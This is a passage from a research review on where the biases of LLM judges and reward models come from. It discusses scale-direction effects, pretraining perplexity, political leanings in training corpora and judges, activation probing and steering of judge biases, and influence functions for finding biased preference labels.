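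In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale instead, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "poor". A judge that follows the descriptions should reverse its numbers and reach the same verdict. Judges don't always give the same score twice, even with an unchanged prompt, so the researchers also repeated the test with the original scale for comparison. On the SummEval summaries, Gemma 4 31B reached the same verdict 97.7% of the time when they repeated the test and 80.8% of the time when they reversed the scale.

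Reversing the scale reduced agreement more than repetition did in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. Averaging the scores from the two directions brought judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, though the gains were mostly small. The scale's direction therefore affects verdicts even when the written criteria stay the same.

Pretraining is a plausible source of both habits. People also favour round numbers, school marks often cluster in the upper part of the scale, and in ordinary text five stars are better than one. But instruction data and preference data can contain the same conventions. Asato and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned judges, so neither study shows when the habits arose. Earlier research cited by Asato and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models in particular often fail to produce uniform random numbers, so instruction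 tuning may strengthen the preference for certain numbers. This would be easy to check by asking the pretrained and tuned versions of one model for random numbers, with the same few examples in the prompt.

### Subtracting a pretrained model's likelihood

If pretraining makes a judge overrate probable text, subtracting a pretrained model's score should improve its verdicts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, tried this with

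corrected score = tuned model's score − α · pretrained model's score

after putting both scores on the same scale. The tuned model was text-davinci-003 and the pretrained one was davinci-002, which they describe as its version without instruction tuning. An answer that the pretrained model scores highly and the tuned model doesn't is probably fluent but off the point, and the subtraction lowers its score.

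The researchers tested the method on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer in each pair follows the instruction and the other doesn't. One of its five sets contains ordinary pairs, and the other four are adversarial, with wrong answers that tend to look better on the surface. They extracted scores from the tuned model in two ways, one based on log-probabilities and one on the logits of its generated verdict.

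| Scoring method and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, average of five sets | 48.9% | 67.0% |
| Log-probabilities, ordinary pairs | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| Verdict logits, average of five sets | 43.0% | 66.9% |
| Verdict logits, ordinary pairs | 76.0% | 72.5% |

The large gains come from the adversarial pairs. On ordinary pairs, one method improved slightly and the other got worse. Accuracy on both kinds of pair fell when α rose above 0.8, which suggests that the pretrained model's score also contains useful information about quality.

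The researchers attribute the bias mainly to pretraining, because this correction worked better than asking a judge to rate superficial quality and subtracting that rating. But they tested the second correction on a different judge, GPT-4, which had less room to improve because its average accuracy was already 65.2%.

Another problem with using the log-probability method as evidence about judges is that it appears to score an answer by the probability of the answer's own text. If so, it favours probable text by construction, and subtracting the pretrained model's log-probability gives something close to an implicit reward. The result suggests that how much later training changed an answer's log-probability is a better guide to instruction-following than raw probability, but it doesn't show that a judge asked for a verdict has inherited a preference for probable text. The improvement in the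 verdict logits is more relevant to that question, although it comes from a single pair of models.

### Judges with only pretraining

A more direct approach is to use pretrained models as judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on 500 questions from each of three datasets. They put two worked examples in the prompt so that the pretrained models would give a verdict. They measured self-preference as the percentage of wins a judge gave its own answers minus the percentage a panel of three other models gave those answers.

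On general instructions, pretrained Llama 3.1 8B had a self-preference score of 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for its chat version. Chen and colleagues conclude that self-preference already exists after pretraining and that later training doesn't necessarily make it worse.

However, the size of the pretrained model's score is misleading. Suppose the panel gives a weak model's answers only 20% of the wins. If that model judged at random, it would give them 50%, so its self-preference score would be 30 points even though it had no preference for its own text. This could also explain why small models tend to have higher scores than large ones. Against a much larger Llama model, Qwen 2.5 scored 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 14 billion. A fairer test would pair models whose answers the panel rates equally.

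Another experiment in the same paper shows that instruction data affects self-preference. The researchers tuned the pretrained Llama 8B and Qwen 7B on the same 200,000 conversations and had each model judge both sets of answers. Their self-preference scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions trained by Meta and Alibaba. The shared data probably made the two models' answers more alike, so there was less difference for either judge to favour. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining preference may come from pretraining, but with 500 questions a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

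Style also accounts for part of the preference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the pretrained Llama 8B's score against the 70B version fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting may also narrow the quality gap, which would lower the score of a judge that chooses at random.

### Which model's perplexity?

Most of the studies that link verdicts to perplexity calculated it with a tuned model, often the judge itself. That is reasonable for measuring how familiar a text is to the judge, but it can't show where the familiarity came from. A tuned model's log-probability for an answer y has two parts:

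log tuned(y) = log pretrained(y) + [log tuned(y) − log pretrained(y)]

The first part is how probable the text already was after pretraining. The second is what instruction tuning and preference training changed.

In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 began by explaining that it was a language model and couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 gave a list. People preferred the list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Few authors in a pretraining corpus introduce themselves as language models, so GPT-4 probably learned this opening after pretraining. Such a sentence might have a perplexity of 20 under the pretrained model and 2 under the tuned one. A study that measured only the tuned model's perplexity would count the sentence as familiar, and a reader might wrongly attribute that familiarity to pretraining.

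Researchers could calculate both parts for each answer and use them, along with human quality ratings, as separate predictors of the verdict. If verdicts followed the first part, that would be much better evidence for a pretraining origin than any correlation with the judge's own perplexity. If they followed the second, judges would mainly be rewarding the style they learned as chat assistants. The distinction would be less clear for pretraining corpora that contain chatbot conversations, because some of the assistant style would then appear in the first part.

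The verdicts that Awuni and colleagues collected would be a good place to start. All four model families have public pretrained checkpoints, and the extra measurement needs only one more model pass per answer. The result would still be a correlation. To test causation, researchers would have to reword answers to change their probability under the pretrained model while keeping their quality and the shift from later training about the same.

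## Political leanings in training text and in judges

A pretraining corpus contains opinions as well as familiar wording. If one political side's opinions are more common, a model could learn to assign them higher probability or to associate them with good writing, and a judge built on that model might score them higher. Researchers have measured the political content of training text and the political preferences of judges, and in a few cases they have changed the text to test the effect.

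### Counting political text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models whose corpora do not overlap. Two mid-sized language models, one Qwen and one Gemma, classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
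|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2, pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, instruction tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

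Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The instruction and preference data contained less political text, but it was more one-sided.

These percentages are small enough for classifier errors to matter. In OLMo's main pretraining corpus, the gap between left- and right-leaning documents is 1.67% of all documents. On a test set of US news articles labelled by people, the classifiers wrongly labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. They must make fewer such errors on ordinary web pages, since they labelled only 6% of OLMo's corpus as political. But if neutral pages wrongly labelled as left-leaning made up 1.5% of the corpus, they would account for nearly the whole gap.

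However, the classifiers found only 59% of the left-leaning news articles, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones, and often mislabeled left-leaning articles as neutral. The real skew could therefore be larger than the table shows.

As a check, the researchers matched documents to 94 popular US news sites that people had labelled by political leaning. In the three corpora that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning sites. Since 74 of the 94 sites (79%) counted as left-leaning, the corpora seem mostly to reflect the balance of popular news sites. The check isn't fully independent because it used only documents that the classifiers had already labelled left or right.

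### Comparing the text with the models

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. They defined a corpus's stance on an issue as

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance score of 0.59. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version.

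The correlation between data and model across the eight issues averaged 0.88. It was 0.92 for the pretrained OLMo and its main corpus, 0.96 for the instruction-tuned OLMo and its instruction data, and 0.88 for Falcon. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers. They conclude that the match between data and behaviour is already established during pretraining.

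These correlations show that the data and the models lean the same way, but they hardly test whether a model also learned how its corpus's lean varies from issue to issue. The paper codes a left-wing position as supporting four of the eight policies and opposing the other four, so any corpus and any model that both lean left will be highly correlated. Using the paper's document counts, we can calculate that a model leaning left by exactly the same amount on every issue would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon's.

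The pretraining corpora are also too similar to show which text a model learned from. The average correlation between their stances was 0.96. Given the published figures, the pretrained OLMo must correlate at least 0.76 with RefinedWeb, which it was not trained on. With only three model families, anything else they have in common could produce the same match. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the models.

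A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. The pretrained OLMo had no significant stance on two of the eight issues, while its later checkpoints leaned the same way by different amounts. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that pretrained models are often fairly neutral politically and that instruction-tuned models lean further left. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that instruction data changes a model's stances quickly. But pretrained models are bad at answering survey questions, which could hide a leaning they already have.

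### Judges trained only on facts

Pythia's corpus had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text among the pretraining corpora, and the most informative experiment on judges also starts from Pythia. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair has one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, such as a call for police reform and a call for more police powers.

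Three public reward models all gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the models also differed in their preference labels and training methods.

Ordinary preference labels record subjective opinions, so the researchers next trained judges on labels that should have had nothing to do with politics. They used four datasets of true and false answers: school science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and simple statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset, five times each. The judges gave left-leaning statements a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

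These Pythia models had only been pretrained, so neither instruction tuning nor earlier preference labels can explain the result, which is an advantage over most of the experiments on judges. The remaining possible sources are pretraining, the truth labels and the test statements.

The trend with size is harder to interpret because the researchers updated every weight in the smallest model but used LoRA for the two larger ones, which may have left more of the starting model intact. *Large Means Left* (2025) also found that larger language models leaned further left when responding to political statements. It suggests training data as the likely source but does not test this.

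Fulay and colleagues checked the truth labels for political content. Using a keyword search followed by manual review, they found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, including 35 science questions about climate change. They removed these examples before training the judges.

The researchers also tested whether stylistic cues could explain the bias. If words such as "not" are more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a judge could learn to penalize those words without learning anything about politics. They trained a simple classifier on the same labels using only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the left-leaning preference on the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may well explain the result there. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the Pythia judges. Simple word cues are therefore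 unlikely to explain most of the bias, although the classifier could have missed subtler cues, such as tone.

Another possibility is that the left-leaning statements were more accurate, or at least more like accurate text. If so, the gap should be widest on topics where one side disputes scientific findings. By our calculation from the paper's regression, the judges trained on facts favoured the left by only 0.07 points on climate change but by 0.23 on labor unions, and they favoured the right by 0.15 on the death penalty. Disagreements about unions and the death penalty are largely about values, so accuracy is a poor explanation for this pattern. It might better explain the results of the three public reward models, whose gap was widest on climate change.

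A leaning inherited from pretraining is therefore a plausible explanation. If pretraining led Pythia to represent true statements and left-leaning statements in similar ways, as with warmth and helpfulness in the earlier example, labels that reward truth would also raise the scores of left-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues did not test this and leave the origin of the bias open.

GPT-3.5 wrote all the test statements, which further complicates the results. When the researchers had a small Gemma model classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, and the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. If GPT-3.5 also tended to phrase left-leaning views more agreeably, the judges may have rewarded the phrasing.

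### Changing the text and keeping the labels

The best way to test for an inherited leaning is to change a model's pretraining text before training it on any labels. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with RoBERTa, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. They continued its pretraining on left- or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit, after filtering out text that seemed hateful. They then trained the four resulting models and the original to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labels and settings for each.

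Training on left-leaning Reddit posts had the largest effect on RoBERTa's political leaning, moving its score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most of the other changes were small.

The table shows how well each version detected hate speech against four of the ten groups in the data, with higher scores being better:

| Further pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
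|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.93 | 90.19 | 86.22 | 85.63 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.84 | 89.96 | 85.13 | 86.20 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.81 | 88.91 | 86.35 | 86.93 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.03 | 88.43 | 86.86 | 83.69 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text were 1 to 2 points better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting it against white people. The paper reports the same pattern for men, but the right-leaning Reddit version had the lowest score for men. Overall accuracy on this dataset ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%.

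The training text also affected verdicts on misinformation. Both left-leaning versions accepted a false item about water prices that quoted Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, while the original model and both right-leaning versions rejected it. Both right-leaning versions accepted a false item about Donald Trump's claims on crime, which the other three models rejected. In general, models were stricter with news sources of the opposite political leaning.

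This experiment shows that pretraining text can change a model's later verdicts, even after training on about 77,000 labelled examples of hate speech. But the effect was small and may not be purely political, because the partisan corpora probably also differed in vocabulary and quality. The partisan text also came just before the labels in RoBERTa's training. The same text scattered through a full pretraining run might have had less influence.

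More recent studies of partisan moderation change the prompt instead of the corpus. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B labelled more content as hateful when given a left-wing persona, whichever political group the content targeted. Two larger models became more sensitive to hate speech against their persona's side. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also uses personas, and some of the hate-speech data that Feng and colleagues used. These studies show that a prompt can change a judge's verdicts, but they don't show what pretraining contributed to those verdicts.

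Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, changed the pretraining corpus but measured the model's answers rather than its verdicts. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web pages. They then gave each version the same standard post-training in English.

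All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

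The leaning survived post-training, but that training was in English and probably contained few examples that could have corrected it. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen if the post-training data covered Chinese politics.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) asked models to judge international events, for example by deciding whose military action was justified, and attributed their geopolitical bias to post-training rather than pretraining data. This is compatible with the finding by Waight and colleagues that adding text can create a leaning, because this study examined when existing models acquired theirs.

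Nobody seems to have trained a judge on the truth labels after partisan pretraining. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of Pythia on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text, then train both on Fulay and colleagues' science questions. If the copy given right-leaning text favoured right-leaning statements, that would be good evidence that judges inherit their leaning from pretraining. If both copies still favoured left-leaning statements by the same amount, the labels or the test statements would be more likely causes.

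### Whose opinions do reward models match?

A judge that prefers left-leaning statements doesn't necessarily have opinions that resemble those of left-wing people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle Yang (2025) compared seven reward models with US survey respondents on 493 questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Yang converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population giving different answers, and measured how close these were to the percentages for 60 demographic groups.

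Overall agreement between reward models and people depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset of conversations with people from many countries, agreement with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the seven models ranked the US groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.83 for political parties and only 0.05 for US citizenship.

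The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. This is surprising because two of the seven models, UltraRM and one from OpenAssistant, favoured left-leaning statements in Fulay and colleagues' tests.

The way Yang measures agreement might explain the difference. Suppose a reward model scores "yes" slightly higher than "no", and the formula turns those scores into 55% and 45%. A group that splits 50–50 is only 5 points away, while a group in which 90% answer "yes" is 35 points away, even though the model also scores "yes" higher. Reward models with small score differences will therefore seem to match divided groups best. This could also be why groups with more extreme political views ranked low.

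The seven models differed in both their starting models and their training, so the study can't separate their effects. OpenAssistant released three of the models, one built on DeBERTa and two on Pythia. On questions designed to reveal stereotypes, the DeBERTa-based model tended to prefer the stereotyped answer, while the Pythia-based models tended to prefer an answer saying there wasn't enough information. The starting model may explain this difference, but the paper doesn't establish that the three were trained with the same labels and settings.

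Yang also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with the group's answer. The effects were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064. Most models matched the target groups better without the added text.

One reason could be that preference datasets contain few pairs in which the user's background changes which answer is preferred. The chat models in the moderation experiments did respond to political personas, so prompted judges may be easier to steer, although the tasks were very different. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models might respond better.

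### Politics, countries and cultures in prompted judges

Prompted judges can also treat political positions unevenly. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges on a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer, using a scale on which positive scores mean left. Their average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, respectively. The judges clearly distinguished the three answers but placed the balanced one somewhat to the left. This isn't evidence that they prefer left-wing answers, because a judge that treated its own left-wing views as neutral would probably have placed a balanced answer to the right. The balanced answer may itself have leaned left, since the test used only one answer of each kind.

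A judge's responses to abstract political statements may also be a poor guide to its verdicts on practical questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 language models a Swiss political questionnaire and found the usual agreement with left-wing politicians. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, their votes were more centrist and varied between languages. Two voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative. A judge that favours left-leaning one-sentence statements might therefore show a different preference, or none, when comparing two detailed policy essays.

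Evidence on national bias in judges is limited. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 rated pairs of answers about international conflicts for bias. Hiding the countries' names changed the scores only slightly, which suggests that the judges relied little on which countries were involved. *Jury Duty* (2026) tested image-reading judges on culturally ambiguous situations and found that their average rating was in line with the American average. Neither study traces its result to a stage of training.

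*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the most direct claim about pretraining. It found that Skywork's reward model built on Qwen scored answers most consistently across languages when the prompt was in Chinese, while two reward models built on Llama and Gemma were biased toward English. The paper hypothesises that these differences reflect the mix of languages in each model's pretraining data. This is plausible, but the reward models came from different training pipelines, and later training could also have favoured one language.

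A fairer test would use the judges that Christian and colleagues trained from Llama, Gemma and Qwen on the same preference labels. The published results on agency, communion and moral foundations concern English words, so they don't show whether the judges also differ by language or culture. Having the judges score the same answers in Chinese and English would show whether the difference remains when the labels are the same. Any remaining difference might still not come from pretraining, because all three starting models were chat models, which had already been trained further after pretraining.

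## Looking inside the judge and tracing verdicts to training examples

Comparing judges or swapping their labels gives only indirect evidence of where a preference came from. It seems more direct to probe a judge's activations for the preference, or to use data attribution to estimate which training examples produced it.

### Fitting a direction to a bias

To find a bias inside a judge, researchers need pairs of inputs that differ in one irrelevant respect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added seven kinds of misleading cues. One cue is a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Others attribute the answer to GPT-2 or to an extremist, or change its length or tone. Seven prompted judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then scored each version from 1 to 10.

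Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, with the other judges in between. Favourable cues had much less effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the note about unhappy reviewers lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points on average. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46 points, so this judge may have been reacting partly to any mention of reviewers.

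The researchers then examined the activations of three of the judges. In the simplest version, they fitted a direction v for each cue much as Fein and colleagues had done for length, by averaging the difference that the cue made to the internal state h over many pairs. They used only pairs in which the cue had clearly moved the score, with a threshold of two points. To test a direction, they changed the state at one layer and let the rest of the network run as usual:

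h_new = h + α v

If v affects the score, a positive α should make the judge score a clean answer as if it contained the cue, and a negative α should undo the effect of a real cue. Both effects appeared for the three unfavourable cues tested, and at least 93% of the judge's outputs remained valid. A random direction of the same length shifted the scores at most a tenth as much.

A direction fitted to a different cue shifted the scores 40% to 50% as much as the direction fitted to the cue being tested. Each direction is therefore partly specific to its cue and probably partly general. Because the researchers chose pairs in which the score had moved, part of v may just reflect that the judge is about to give a low mark.

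The directions also helped predict which answers the judge would mark down. On three benchmarks left out of the fitting, the predictions had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. (AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

### Present, influential and used

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that researchers can decode some information from a judge's activations, that they can change the verdict by editing those activations, and that the judge itself used the information to reach its verdict. The experiments support the first two claims and leave the third open. Xu and colleagues likewise say that their directions are sufficient to move scores, not that judges normally rely on them.

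On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of that agreement could have come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the classifier still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels.

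The activations therefore contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. But the classifier had learned from human labels for that benchmark, so it may have combined features in a way the judge never does.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activations of 41 judges. Switching off a few attention heads reduced the judges' bias towards an answer's position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a length direction eliminated the length bias, as it had in reward models, but didn't change the judges' agreement with people. Directions taken from one judge also shifted the scores of others, which could be explained by similar pretraining text or similar instruction data.

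### When did the judge learn it?

All of these experiments use a fully trained judge, so they can show that a feature is present and affects the verdict, but not when the judge learned it.

Suppose a judge has an internal direction for "other reviewers disliked this" and gives lower scores when that direction is more active. Pretraining on product reviews could have created both the direction and its link to low scores, or it could have created only the direction, with preference labels adding the link later. A probe would fit equally well in either case, and removing the direction would have the same effect.

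A feature's layer is also not evidence of which training stage produced it, because pretraining and full fine-tuning both update every layer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity tracked length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words shared with the question. In two reward models, most of these neurons were in the early layers. Xu and colleagues found that their bias signal became clearer in later layers. The results are compatible, because detecting bold text takes little processing, while Xu and colleagues had selected pairs by their effect on the score.

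Neurons that track a feature may also have little effect on the verdict. When Shinoda and colleagues fixed the activity of these neurons at its median, accuracy on pairs whose better answer was shorter rose only from 89.3% to 89.4% in one model and from 77.9% to 78.0% in the other.

A reward model's head offers a slightly better clue, because developers normally add it at the start of preference training. In the *BiasReducer* experiments, Liu and colleagues trained an encoder to detect attributes such as length and confidence from natural differences between answers and from controlled rewrites. For each attribute, they calculated a direction c along which the hidden state varies with that attribute, then changed the head's weights w:

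w_new = w − λ [(w·c) / (c·c)] c

Setting λ = 1 removes the whole component of w along c. The researchers used labelled data to choose λ for each attribute, limiting how much the edit could reduce accuracy. They could then choose which attributes to correct on a new dataset without knowing which answers people preferred.

The edit raised average accuracy by 18.0 points on Chatbot Arena pairs in which style conflicted with the human vote. Gains ranged from 7 points for a small Llama-based model to 36 for one built on Mistral, whose accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. The average gain on JudgeBiasBench was 6.9 points.

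The head must have acquired its weight on these attributes during preference training, though possibly as a side effect of overlap between length and quality in the starting model's representation. Liu and colleagues calculated c from the finished reward models, so their results can't show how much of that overlap existed before preference training.

### Predicting a prompt's average score

Researchers can also test how well one language model's internal states predict a different model's rewards. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) fed prompts to Qwen3-8B and used its state at the last token to predict the average score that a reward model gave to answers to each prompt. On prompts left out of the fitting, the predictions explained 11% to 40% of the variance, depending on the reward model.

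There are several problems with reading this as evidence that pretraining determines a good part of a judge's score. The researchers call the model "the Qwen3-8B base model", which could mean a pretrained checkpoint or Alibaba's chat model. Only one of the main reward models in the study was built on Qwen, and most were built on Llama, so the predictions can't depend mainly on inherited weights. A much simpler numerical summary of the prompt's text already explained 7% to 31%. Qwen's states may therefore mostly record what each prompt is about.

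The result also concerns prompts rather than the choice between answers. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how the answers compare, so a model could predict each prompt's average score perfectly and still be unable to predict which answer would win.

A prompt's average score does matter when a developer filters a dataset by keeping the highest-scoring answers across many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of answers in one dataset, with and without subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. Subtracting it lowered the human helpfulness rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, for all six main reward models.

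Reward model scores also seem to depend more on the prompt than human ratings do. On another dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain how scores differ between prompts, so these differences could come from the starting model or from side effects of preference training.

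A different loss can correct them. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 billion parameters to match both the average human rating for each prompt and the differences in rating between its answers. Those judges selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than judges trained only on the differences did, but were slightly less accurate when comparing answers to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

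### The same probe before and after

To find out when a judge acquired a feature, researchers could fit the same probe to the pretrained checkpoint, the instruction-tuned checkpoint and the finished judge, using the same texts and layer each time. They could then compare the probes' accuracy and the cosines between their directions. None of these studies of judges makes that comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted probes to the states of three reward models, and the probes explained 38% to 65% of the variance in average scores, but the inputs differed from those they gave Qwen.

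Two closer precedents come from work outside judging. Razin and colleagues could separate agreeing from disagreeing answers in pretrained models, and Gupta and colleagues found attention heads behind several cue-induced biases in models that had not yet been instruction-tuned. These results make it plausible that many of the features judges use are already present after pretraining.

A model can represent an attribute without scoring responses higher for having it, so a better test would take the direction found in the pretrained checkpoint, add it to the finished judge's activations, and measure the change in score. A large change would mean that the judge relies on a distinction learned in pretraining, although preference training might have determined whether that distinction raises or lowers the score.

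### The influence formula

Data attribution starts from the training examples instead of the activations. An influence function estimates how a quantity f would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example z, the formula is

influence of z on f = −(gradient of f) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z)

The gradient of the loss on z shows how that loss changes with each weight, and its negative is the direction in which training on z moves the weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Multiplying the negative gradient by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how the weights would move, with less movement in directions where the loss on the other examples would rise sharply. The gradient of f converts that movement into a change in the quantity of interest.

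In a hypothetical model with one weight, let the gradient of f be 3, the Hessian 4 and the gradient of the loss on z be 2. The influence is −3 × ¼ × 2 = −1.5. With 1,000 training examples, adding a second copy of z would lower f by about 0.0015, and removing z would raise it by about the same amount. If the loss curved less, with a Hessian of 1, the effect would be four times as large.

To study one verdict, a researcher could set f to the difference between the two answers' scores. Published work on reward models usually sets f to the total loss on a small validation set, so a positive influence means that the training label raised that loss.

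### Finding biased labels

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method could find biased labels they had planted. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a separate copy, they flipped 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each version and calculated every label's influence on a validation set in which concise or less sycophantic answers won.

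The influence scores detected the planted length labels with an AUC of 0.80 and the sycophantic ones with an AUC of 0.71. In the original data, human reviewers judged that 47 of the 100 labels with the most harmful influence scores were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

Which labels count as harmful depends on the validation set. When Min and colleagues used validation pairs from another dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. If the validation set had favoured long answers, different labels would presumably have counted as harmful.

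Retraining is a stricter test. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a small Llama judge on about 8,500 pairs of summaries, removed the labels with the most harmful estimated influence, and retrained it. Removing 10% of the labels raised accuracy by 1.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

They also removed the 30% of labels that seemed most helpful. Accuracy fell to about 56% when they chose the labels by influence, and to chance when they chose them by gradient similarity, a simpler method that leaves out the Hessian. Gradient similarity was therefore better at finding the labels that contributed most to the judge's accuracy.

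### Why pretraining documents are missing

Both studies rank preference labels against one another. They hold the starting model fixed and leave its pretraining documents out of the formula, so some label would rank first even if a judge's preference came entirely from pretraining.

We also cannot add up the influences to find the labels' share of a verdict. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so their influences on any verdict sum to zero. The sum would be zero whether the labels had created the preference or barely affected it.

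Tracing a verdict to pretraining documents would require following two stages of training. A document changes the pretrained weights, which affect where preference training begins and how it proceeds. The usual formula assumes one training set and one loss, so it would need an extra term for how the judge's final weights depend on its pretrained weights.

The corpus is also enormous. In Min and colleagues' experiments, a single gradient was 160 megabytes, even for only 42 million added LoRA weights, about half a percent of the model's size. They compressed each gradient to 256 kilobytes, and processing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours. At that rate, a billion documents would need 256 terabytes of storage and about 111,000 hours of computing. A large company could divide this work between many GPUs, but the estimate leaves out gradients for the model's original weights.

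In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) worked with much smaller models, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They still scored only a sample of about 5 million sentences because scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. Their project used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs.

### How faithful are the estimates?

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Trajectory-based methods partly avoid this problem by tracking an example's effect through the training steps, but they introduce errors of their own.

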